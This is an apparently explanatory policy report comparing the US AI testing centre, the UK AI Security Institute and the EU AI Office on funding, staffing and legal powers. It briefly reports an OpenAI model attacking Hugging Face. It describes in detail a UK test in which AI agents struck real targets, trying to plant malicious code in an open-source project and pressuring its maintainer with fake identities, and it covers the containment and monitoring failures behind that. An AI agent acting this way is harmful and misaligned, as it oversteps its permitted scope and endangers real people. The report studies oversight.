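Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House on 29 September and announced a "Super Intelligence Force" the following Sunday, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In November the White House told the Associated Press that he had formally established it. He had also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks. The statement, as the Associated Press reported it, mentioned no budget or staff for the force. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the testing centre.

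The force could become a well-staffed body, become a small coordinating committee or exist mostly in name. A coordinating committee would need few staff, but it would have to get test results from elsewhere, most likely from the centre and the NSA. The centre's shortage of money would then matter more. If the force hired its own testers instead, it would compete with the centre for the same small group of experts. Four months after the June order, the government had several new instruments but had not publicly explained who tests what.

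### Closer to the president

The former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had requested informal reports, but did not claim that anyone had changed a finding. Critics fear that findings could yet be changed to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy on such powerful technology.

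Others think that the centre could become more prominent, and perhaps better funded, if it were closer to Trump. The argument about prominence is fairly strong, because people the president listens to influenced the decisions about Mythos much more than the centre's test results did. An office that nobody has to listen to may have more influence if its staff talk regularly to someone who makes the decisions.

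The argument about money is weaker. The president had already asked in April for nearly three times the centre's appropriation, well before anyone reported the new arrangement. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". The White House therefore already supported more money for the centre, but Congress had not appropriated it. A president who cared more about the centre could push Congress harder or move people to it from other agencies, but there was no sign of either by early November.

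Informal reporting may also leave Congress or an auditor with much less to examine. When an office reports through official channels, there is usually a record of who received a finding and what they did with it. The lack of such a record would matter less if the centre were also publishing its results, because outsiders could compare them with what the government did. Now that publication has stopped, the White House may be the only audience for some of the centre's most important work.

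### Congress and the 2027 budget

Members of both parties want to give the centre more money, but they have not settled on an amount. Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name since 2023, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War, partly because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth may conflict with safety testing.

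Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" and wanted $100 million a year. The committee did not adopt the higher figure, and reports differ on why. FedScoop and Roll Call say he offered an amendment but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, says a procedural rule blocked amendments before anyone could formally introduce them. The rule barred bills from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre.

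Roll Call quotes Obernolte from the committee meeting, so its account is better evidence that he offered the amendment. The rule may still explain why he withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum. Its Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured an increase, but warned against authorizing the centre in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". A proposal with that much support would not normally fail because it lacked a precise estimate. Babin's warning makes more sense if a higher figure would have caused procedural trouble later.

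Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because with $100 million and few expert posts, the centre would have to spend much of the money on contractors, computing or less specialized staff.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. At the hearing with Kratsios the next day, Obernolte said the incident underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission", and predicted that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

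The money depends on the fiscal 2027 appropriations, which were still unfinished in early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee had approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill includes $725 million for NIST's research, excluding members' local projects, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. This is $119 million less than in 2026 and close to what the president requested, so a larger budget for the centre would have to come from a smaller research budget.

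The Senate was more generous to NIST. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills, including one for the Commerce Department. That bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which mentions AI but gives no amount for the centre. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST as a way to make the country more competitive. For the centre, the details of the final agreement matter more than this general support. Its whole appropriation in 2026 depended on a phrase beginning "up to", and the House and Senate could repeat that phrase with a larger number or the same one.

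A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December while negotiations continued, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgaps normally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending. For the centre that means about $10 million a year, now that the loan's two years are over, and no new money for the 34 posts. Neither the president's request nor the House committee's vote is a binding commitment to change this. The centre therefore began fiscal 2027 with about a third less money than the year before, while more people in Washington were asking for its help.

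## How did the UK build a well-staffed institute without legal powers?

The British government started its testing institute in 2023 with £100 million (about $135 million), according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. This was more than four times what Congress gave the US centre over the next three fiscal years. The institute hired researchers from leading AI companies, and those companies let it test their models before release, although it has no legal power to make them do so.

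### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team working on large general-purpose models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, according to *Nate Burnikell*, the official biography of its head of safety. Burnikell and Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, had both worked earlier on the government's Covid-19 taskforce. Ilott's official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists that work and a senior post in the prime minister's private office. Both men had therefore seen the government build a team quickly, and Ilott already knew people at No 10 whose support a new team would need.

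In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. Kanishka Narayan, who became AI minister later that year, gave two reasons in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), though he added that he had them second-hand. He said AI increasingly had implications for national security, and he was sure the new name also helped to attract "particular types of talent".

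The institute has changed directors twice since mid-2025. Ilott was promoted to run AI policy at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where his responsibilities included the institute. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen ties with the intelligence agencies. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped to set up the institute, became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Unlike the acting head of the US centre, de Zoete had no other agency to run. Burnikell, now chief strategy officer, had also been involved with the institute from the beginning.

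### Hiring outside the usual rules

The institute pays more than the civil service normally does, Transformer reports, but still far less than AI companies do. AISI advertised the director's job in 2026 at £100,000 to £162,500 a year. At October's exchange rate the top of that range is about $218,000, only 12% more than the ordinary federal pay ceiling in Washington. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The higher pay probably helped people who already wanted to work at the institute afford to do so, rather than persuading anyone to leave a company for the money.

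The institute advertises that it can take "nearly all nationalities" for many of its technical jobs, which matters because so few people anywhere have tested or trained a frontier model. Its London location also helps, since many of the staff who build Google DeepMind's Gemini models work there. Foreign recruits may, however, find it harder to get clearance for the most secret work.

The founders also freed the institute from many ordinary civil service procedures. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that this let it act like "great startups within government". Speed is particularly useful in hiring, because candidates with other offers may not wait months for a department to finish its paperwork.

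Senior recruits from AI companies made the institute more credible to other researchers. Geoffrey Irving came from DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser, so staff could expect their results to reach Downing Street. The institute kept this connection after the prime minister who appointed her left office. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, asked the institute to publish a letter in which its directors had briefed him on growing risks. The institute published it the same day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

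The lack of legal powers may have helped the institute recruit. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that many of the UK institute's staff may work entirely on advanced models, outside any regulatory system. Scientists there can do research much like a company's, without writing compliance letters or defending fines in court. If this freedom helped attract them, giving the institute enforcement duties might make it harder to recruit the same people.

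### Staff numbers and a flat budget

In August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, including about 90 technical staff. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of its department, DSIT (2026). Narayan again put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred" in October. The technical team seems to have grown by at least a tenth in a year, much more slowly than in its first two years. The 2026 figures do not cover other staff, so the total may have risen or fallen.

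Slower growth is consistent with the budget. The June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years ahead, gave the institute £240 million, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. That October, DSIT (2025) published yearly figures of £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million (about $80 million at October 2026's exchange rate) for each of the next four years.

According to a footnote to those figures, the funding is meant "to maintain current operations". But it falls by 9% in the first year, and after that inflation reduces what it can buy. The table assumes inflation of 2% a year, the Bank of England's target. Its last column adds the £120 million the government announced in October 2026, assuming the institute spends it evenly over three years.

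| Financial year | Original plan | Original plan in 2025–26 prices | With the extra £120m, in 2025–26 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66m | £66.0m | £66.0m |
| 2026–27 | £60m | £58.8m | £58.8m |
| 2027–28 | £60m | £57.7m | £96.1m |
| 2028–29 | £60m | £56.5m | £94.2m |
| 2029–30 | £60m | £55.4m | £92.4m |

Under the original plan, the institute would have had 16% less to spend in 2029–30 than in 2025–26, or 19% less if inflation were 3%. A budget of £66 million for 250 staff is £264,000 per person, including computing and research grants. At that rate, the 2029–30 budget would pay for about 210 people. This estimate is rough, partly because DSIT warned that it might move money between years. It also leaves out the rising cost of testing agents on long tasks, so the institute might have fallen behind even if it had kept all its staff.

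The extra money more than fills the gap. Keeping the institute's spending power at its 2025–26 level until 2029–30 would take about £277 million, and the old and new money together come to £360 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the new money as an investment in testing, research and technical standards, but does not say how many years it covers. If the Treasury spreads it over a longer period, the increase will be smaller.

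According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the November Budget also included a much larger sum, a further £500 million, for purposes including tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for councils, hospitals and schools. Most of this money is evidently for bodies other than the institute.

### How voluntary access works

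The institute is legally a directorate, a division of a government department, so ministers can rename, merge or close it without a vote in Parliament. They have already reorganised the departments around it. By September 2026 Narayan held posts in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, although the institute's website still listed it under DSIT at the end of November.

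The institute tests models before release under agreements with the major developers, sometimes with the filters against misuse switched off. It tells the company what it found, and the company decides what to fix and whether to release the model. Some findings then appear in the documents that companies publish with their models. Transformer noted that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the US centre.

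Companies also get expert testing at public expense, and they can tell customers that a government has examined the model. They may also hope that cooperation makes a law seem unnecessary. These motives have been enough to get the institute early access to some of the most sensitive models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

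A company that refused would face no penalty. The institute could still test the public version after release, like any other customer, but the filters would hide much of what the model could do. The institute could fully test only open-weight models. Ministers could criticise the company, and regulators could act later if the product broke the law on data protection, equality or online safety. The government could also threaten to legislate, though that threat becomes less convincing each year without a bill.

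Ministers have other reasons to avoid a quarrel with AI companies. The October package includes an AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no sign that this has influenced any test. But the government relies on these companies for access and for help with its other projects, so it is in a weak position to make demands of them.

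Access may also depend on Washington, since most of the companies are American. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. The institute began testing the next generation of models in October after work with the developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A British statute could require a company that sells in Britain to cooperate, but it would not bind the American government.

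No other British body has a general power to stop a release. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system with serious risks. He could name only the legal conditions on automated decision-making, and said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release. When she pointed out that AI has no equivalent of the approval medicines need, he answered that AI was more like the internet. He argued that early testing by the institute and enforcement afterwards were "an appropriate starting position".

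Chi Onwurah, an MP who attended the session but was not on the committee, asked whether the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Narayan replied that the institute's access to unreleased models was unmatched in the world, and that he had seen no reason to reform its design. This is a fair reply if the only purpose of a statute is to improve access, but it does not address the possibility that access will get worse or that a company will ignore the institute's findings.

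### No AI bill by December 2026

The government has repeatedly promised to legislate on AI where there is evidence of serious gaps in the law, for example in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. But it does not seem to have looked for those gaps systematically. When Onwurah asked about an analysis of gaps that a parliamentary committee had requested in 2023, Narayan said he had not seen a review of that kind covering AI as a whole. He said the government had instead looked at particular harms, such as those to children online.

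In a Lords debate on 16 July 2026, one member praised the institute's research but objected that the institute could not compel companies to engage with it. The minister answered that rules should suit the sector that uses AI, according to Westminster Brief. Such rules make sense for a hospital or a bank but work less well for a frontier model, which may be dangerous before any sector uses it.

Narayan went further in the autumn, arguing that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes the technology lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed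 material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even a ban on training in Britain would not cover models trained in California and sold to British customers.

Pressure for a law also came from Parliament. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation, with duties that depend on how risky a system is. The government's reply of 20 November emphasised the work of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham told senior MPs that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, which would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. He accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards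 before then, but there was still no timetable for a British AI bill.

The best argument for this order is that Britain cannot control frontier AI alone. A British regulator might keep a model off the British market, but it could not stop its release elsewhere, and anyone can copy an open-weight model across a border. Yet Britain could require companies to report incidents or give the institute access without waiting for twenty other governments. A domestic law might also strengthen the case for the proposed compact, because Britain would be asking others to adopt something it had already tried.

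The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may create some new duties. It would require essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the government said it would consider using the bill and the rules around it to deal with AI systems that escape human control, and would look at how to identify and report near misses. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI. Meanwhile, ministers make requests of developers, such as Narayan's in October that they not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

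### The July 2026 test

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. Staff found that an AI agent, during a hacking test, had tried to put malicious code into a real open-source software project. It had also used fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

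The test compared two simulated computer networks, which seven models tried to break into over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A single agent took most of these actions during one long effort. The numbers are too small, and the runs too closely connected, to show how often either model would do this elsewhere. The institute could not tell whether the agent knew its targets were real.

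Several of the causes were in how the institute had set up the runs. Staff had given the agents open internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to see the models' full abilities. They had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents, and the alert came from general security software.

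The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A capable evaluator can easily make this mistake, whereas a small office with access only to public models would probably never have run such a test. An office that tests unreleased models with their safeguards off needs money for containment and live monitoring as well as for testers, and it has to review its precautions with each generation of models. The $84 million estimate for the US centre includes little for computing, so a centre doing similar work might need more.

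The institute published an account of what had happened, including its own errors, and a longer technical report. It promised to restrict internet access unless staff could justify it, to monitor tests as they run, and to check that each task has a legitimate solution. It also began arranging an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. This candour is a good sign, particularly because the disclosure embarrassed both the institute and two companies it depends on for access.

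But the institute chose to be so open, and Parliament had recently found it harder to reach. In July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complains that the institute did not confirm the request until that week and then offered a date when MPs would be away. The incident and the change of director may explain the delay. Still, a statute could require the institute to report to Parliament regularly, whoever runs it and however busy they are.

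### Expertise without power

In October, Narayan defended the government's approach in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) by citing the history of factory regulation. In the early nineteenth century, Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 the government created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan drew the lesson that protecting people takes institutions with expertise as well as laws.

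That is right, and it is a good reason to hire the experts early. A government that passes an AI law first may then spend years looking for people who understand the models. But the story also weakens his argument, because the four inspectors had laws to enforce. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no such law. The Economist called Britain the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector, in a headline cited by the wiki article *AI Security Institute*. But the institute can inspect a company's models only if the company agrees, so it is really a consultant, though perhaps a very good one.

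The institute has the means to do its work, which is to study models, test them and advise the government. It also has more influence than the US centre, though no more legal power. Transformer reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators. The British system still has a gap, because no public body has the job of deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release.

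Other governments have good reason to copy how the institute hires, since higher pay, quick decisions, openness to foreigners and respected scientists in senior posts would help almost any testing office. The link to the head of government is harder to copy. Transformer doubts that the British model would work in Washington, partly because the two systems of government differ. A British prime minister with a majority can usually get money for a favoured team, while an American president has to persuade Congress. Even in Britain, a prime minister with no interest in AI could let the link lapse.

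It would be a mistake to copy the institute's lack of legal powers as though it were part of the design, because the voluntary system works while companies want to cooperate and broadly agree with the institute about what is safe. A narrow law could require developers to provide access before release and to report serious incidents, and a separate regulator could enforce it so that the institute's scientists could continue their research. Without such a law, if the institute concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and its developer disagreed, the prime minister could telephone the company, as Burnham did with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in November, and ask it to wait.

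## Does the EU AI Office have the staff to use its powers?

The EU AI Office has legal powers that its American and British counterparts lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to make AI companies hand over information and open their models to testing. It is part of the European Commission, which can fine those companies. About 70 people work in the two units that enforce the rules. That was enough to send questions to more than 30 companies within a month, but it is probably too few to check the answers by testing every leading developer's models.

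### What the Office can do to a company

The powers apply to providers of general-purpose models. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most capable models, known in the Act as models with systemic risk, must also deal with large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce them.

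Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Transformer counted 27 signatories by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta had not signed by May 2026, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information.

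Christoph describes three powers that the Office can use in sequence:

- Under Article 91, it can require documents and other information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. The provider has to give access, which may include source code.
- Under Article 93, it can require the provider to follow the rules or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

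The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for a company that ignores a request or refuses access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% maximum to both failures.

The Act's better-known maximum fine, 7% or €35 million, is for prohibited uses of AI. Transformer's account of the Office mentions only this figure, but it does not apply to developers that neglect their duties on general-purpose models. Their maximum is 3%, which is lower than the maximums in the EU's laws on online platforms (6%) and data protection (4%). That is still a lot of money for a large company, and the Commission can impose the fine itself without waiting for one of 27 national regulators.

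### An imagined investigation

Suppose a European firm builds software on a model released in the EU and finds that the model readily helps users break into hospital networks. The firm reports this through the Office's channel for such businesses. An official then has to reproduce the problem to decide whether the complaint is serious, and that takes someone who knows how real attackers work.

The Office then requests information. A lawyer can draft the request but needs an engineer to decide what to ask for. If the Office asks only for "safety documentation", the developer can send hundreds of pages that leave out the important test results. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if the developer does not reply, the Commission can send another request, and failing to answer that one can lead to a fine. EU competition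 law has a similar two-step process.

Suppose the developer replies that its model completed only 5% of a set of hacking tasks. An experienced tester would ask how many tokens the model could use, because the UK institute found that a higher token limit let the best models complete tasks about seven times as long. A lawyer might reasonably accept the 5% figure, and the case could end there even though the reply, while accurate, gave the Office very little information.

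Before asking for access to the model, the Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The officials taking part have to know enough about testing to notice what the developer leaves out.

If the answers are still not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It needs engineers to build and run the tests, and secure computers to run them on. It also needs people to watch the runs, because the UK institute's hacking test in July reached real targets. Evaluation is the most demanding step, and the UK institute spends most of its effort on it.

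If the evaluation confirms a serious risk, the Office may hold another dialogue before it demands any measures. The developer might offer to install a better filter within three months. The Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case. This could be a good result for both sides, but someone has to judge whether the filter would work and test it three months later.

Finally, if the developer offers too little and the Office has found a breach, the Commission demands changes or prepares a fine. Officials set out the evidence and hear the company's defence, economists work out a proportionate sum, and lawyers defend the decision in court. The Commission has done this in competition cases for decades and can borrow experienced staff. It is therefore much better staffed for this last stage than for the technical work before it, but a court may not uphold a fine that rests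 on a poor evaluation.

### Two years to reach 140

In May 2024 the Commission said that the Office would employ more than 140 people when it started work that June (Law Society Gazette, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). By autumn 2025 it had just over 125 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. It evidently missed that target, since in June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

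| Date | Whole Office | Enforcement units |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, plan | More than 140 | No figure |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure |
| End of 2025, plan | About 160 | No figure |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | No figure | 36 in the safety unit |
| August 2026 | No figure | 71 in the safety and regulation units |
| 2027, plan | No figure | About 111 in the two units |

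The Office's total headcount overstates how many people enforce the AI Act, because much of the Office does other work. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for societal good". The units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance do most of the enforcement, and they have about half of the staff.

Virkkunen said in June that the safety unit had "over 40" people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 a few weeks later, and the New York Times reported about 40 in late September. Some people may have left over the summer, or the sources may have counted support staff differently. In either case, the unit did not grow much around the time it gained its powers.

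The Office is due to gain more staff. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story from 31 July, says that the Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. According to Politis, the Commission had advertised contract posts and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. The two reports are probably about the same posts, although the Associated Press story makes their start sound closer. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had filled any of them.

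The Office is openly recruiting, which is better evidence that it will get more staff than a promise would be, so it is fairer to call it new than unable to do its work. If the safety unit still has about 40 people at the end of 2027, it will be hard to blame the delay on the Office being new.

The Office's workload has also grown. Amendments to the Act, agreed in May 2026, make the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. It supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines too. The Commission has classed ChatGPT as such a search engine, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but this mainly reduces the work of national authorities. The Office, with 140 people in 2026, therefore has more to do than the Commission planned for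 in 2024.

Much less information is available about the Office's budget. Transformer reports a figure of €46.5 million ($55 million), citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. That is less than half of the UK institute's initial funding, but it is unclear how many years the European figure covers or how much of it is for testing.

### Why hiring was slow

The Office's pay is low for the field. In 2025 it advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI experts earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave managers little room to offer more.

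The procedure takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

Recruits also have to be EU citizens, which rules out most of the people who have built or tested frontier models. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, called the pool of European AI talent "very small". Many of those experts move to the United States for higher pay, or choose European cities with more AI companies than Brussels. The UK institute can also try to recruit these Europeans, but the Office cannot recruit Americans or Britons.

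Managers also feel pressure to balance staff across the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires this and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. If so, it should be the easiest obstacle to remove, at least for a few dozen technical posts. National balance does little to help a team test models for dangerous abilities.

Although these obstacles slowed hiring, the Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's early recruits included Simon Möller from Google, Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute, and Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. At least two of the Office's staff left for the UK institute in London in 2025.

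It is hard to say which obstacle matters most because they all affect the same candidates. The UK institute also pays far less than AI companies, yet it grew quickly. Its faster hiring and looser nationality rules probably explain much of the difference between the two offices. The posts due in 2027 will have the same pay scales and citizenship rule, so the Commission may find it easier to fill them with lawyers and policy officials than with testers.

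The search for a lead scientific adviser to guide the Office's testing and evaluation of models took longest. Applications closed in December 2024, but in autumn 2025 the post was still empty and the safety unit still had no head. By the start of August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, as lead adviser.

The Office therefore went more than a year and a half after the deadline without its most senior scientist. During that time the Code of Practice took effect, and other staff had to prepare for enforcement. They may have done it well, but Abate had only a few days or weeks to choose tests and recruit people before the enforcement powers began, when a new adviser would ideally have had a year.

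### How many people would be enough?

Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units should have at least 200 staff between them. The think tank Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, because the Commission's planned staff and budget looked inadequate for enforcement.

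The two units have 71 people, which is 36% of Voss's number and 44% of Pour Demain's. Filling the 40 new posts would raise those shares to 56% and 69%. The Pour Demain percentages overstate the staffing, because its benchmark covers only general-purpose models and some of the 71 people work on other parts of the Act.

Both benchmarks come from people who want stronger enforcement, and neither is exact, but a separate estimate also suggests that the EU's safety unit is understaffed. The Institute for Progress's costing for the US centre implies about 109 staff to build and run evaluations and write standards, with none for enforcement. The EU's unit has little more than a third as many.

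The Office could need fewer people than these comparisons suggest, because the Act makes companies test their own models and the Office only has to check their work. It could examine a few models closely each year and rely on documents for the rest. The possibility of a close examination may keep other companies honest, as the possibility of an audit does with taxpayers.

That approach depends on the Office being able to recognise a bad document. Several civil society groups, including Pour Demain, made this point in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, so the groups want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. A few dozen people can read the declarations, but checking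 them independently requires many of the same skills as testing a model from scratch.

The Commission's fullest public reply is probably Virkkunen's answer in June to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was helping. She added that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary.

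The emphasis on cybersecurity makes sense after the hacking incidents of 2026, but the Office also has to cover biological risks, and a cybersecurity expert cannot necessarily judge a test of those. Virkkunen did not estimate in her answer how many investigations 40 people could handle. If a serious case took six technical staff half a year, a unit of 40 could handle about 13 cases a year with no other work, and perhaps four or five alongside its routine work. That would cover the most important developers once a year, but not every new model they release.

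Voss had not changed his mind by autumn 2026, when he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. More staff would help with enforcement, but would not by themselves make the Commission quicker.

### Experts from outside

The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation, and the panel can start one by formally warning the Office of a systemic risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair.

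The panel is also new, and first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its 60 experts could add a lot of knowledge, particularly in areas where the Office has only one or two specialists. But they are much less useful for long tests that need people every day for weeks. The experts should not be counted as 60 extra staff, because the Office's own staff still have to give them a clear task and judge their results.

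Evaluation companies and non-profits could do the longer work under contract, but it is hard to find ones that are both skilled and independent. The best evaluators learn by working with AI companies, which may also be their main customers. The Office held a workshop on this problem and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Christoph thinks there are even fewer qualified outside evaluators than the Office's own small staff would suggest. A larger budget for contracts would help only up to a point, because the Office would be competing with companies and other governments for the same few people.

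### Requests, but no announced evaluation or fine

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, only three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. He did not find the requests simple, although the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

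Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how leading developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had ignored informal questions.

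These requests are evidence against the prediction in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), by the Czech site AI Founders, that such a small team would mostly react to complaints. The Office started with broad questions to many companies, as Christoph had recommended to establish routine supervision. But sending the same copyright questions to 30 companies takes little more work than sending them to one, and the strain on staff comes when they have to handle the replies.

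In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers to get their advanced models under control. He said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but no recall followed.

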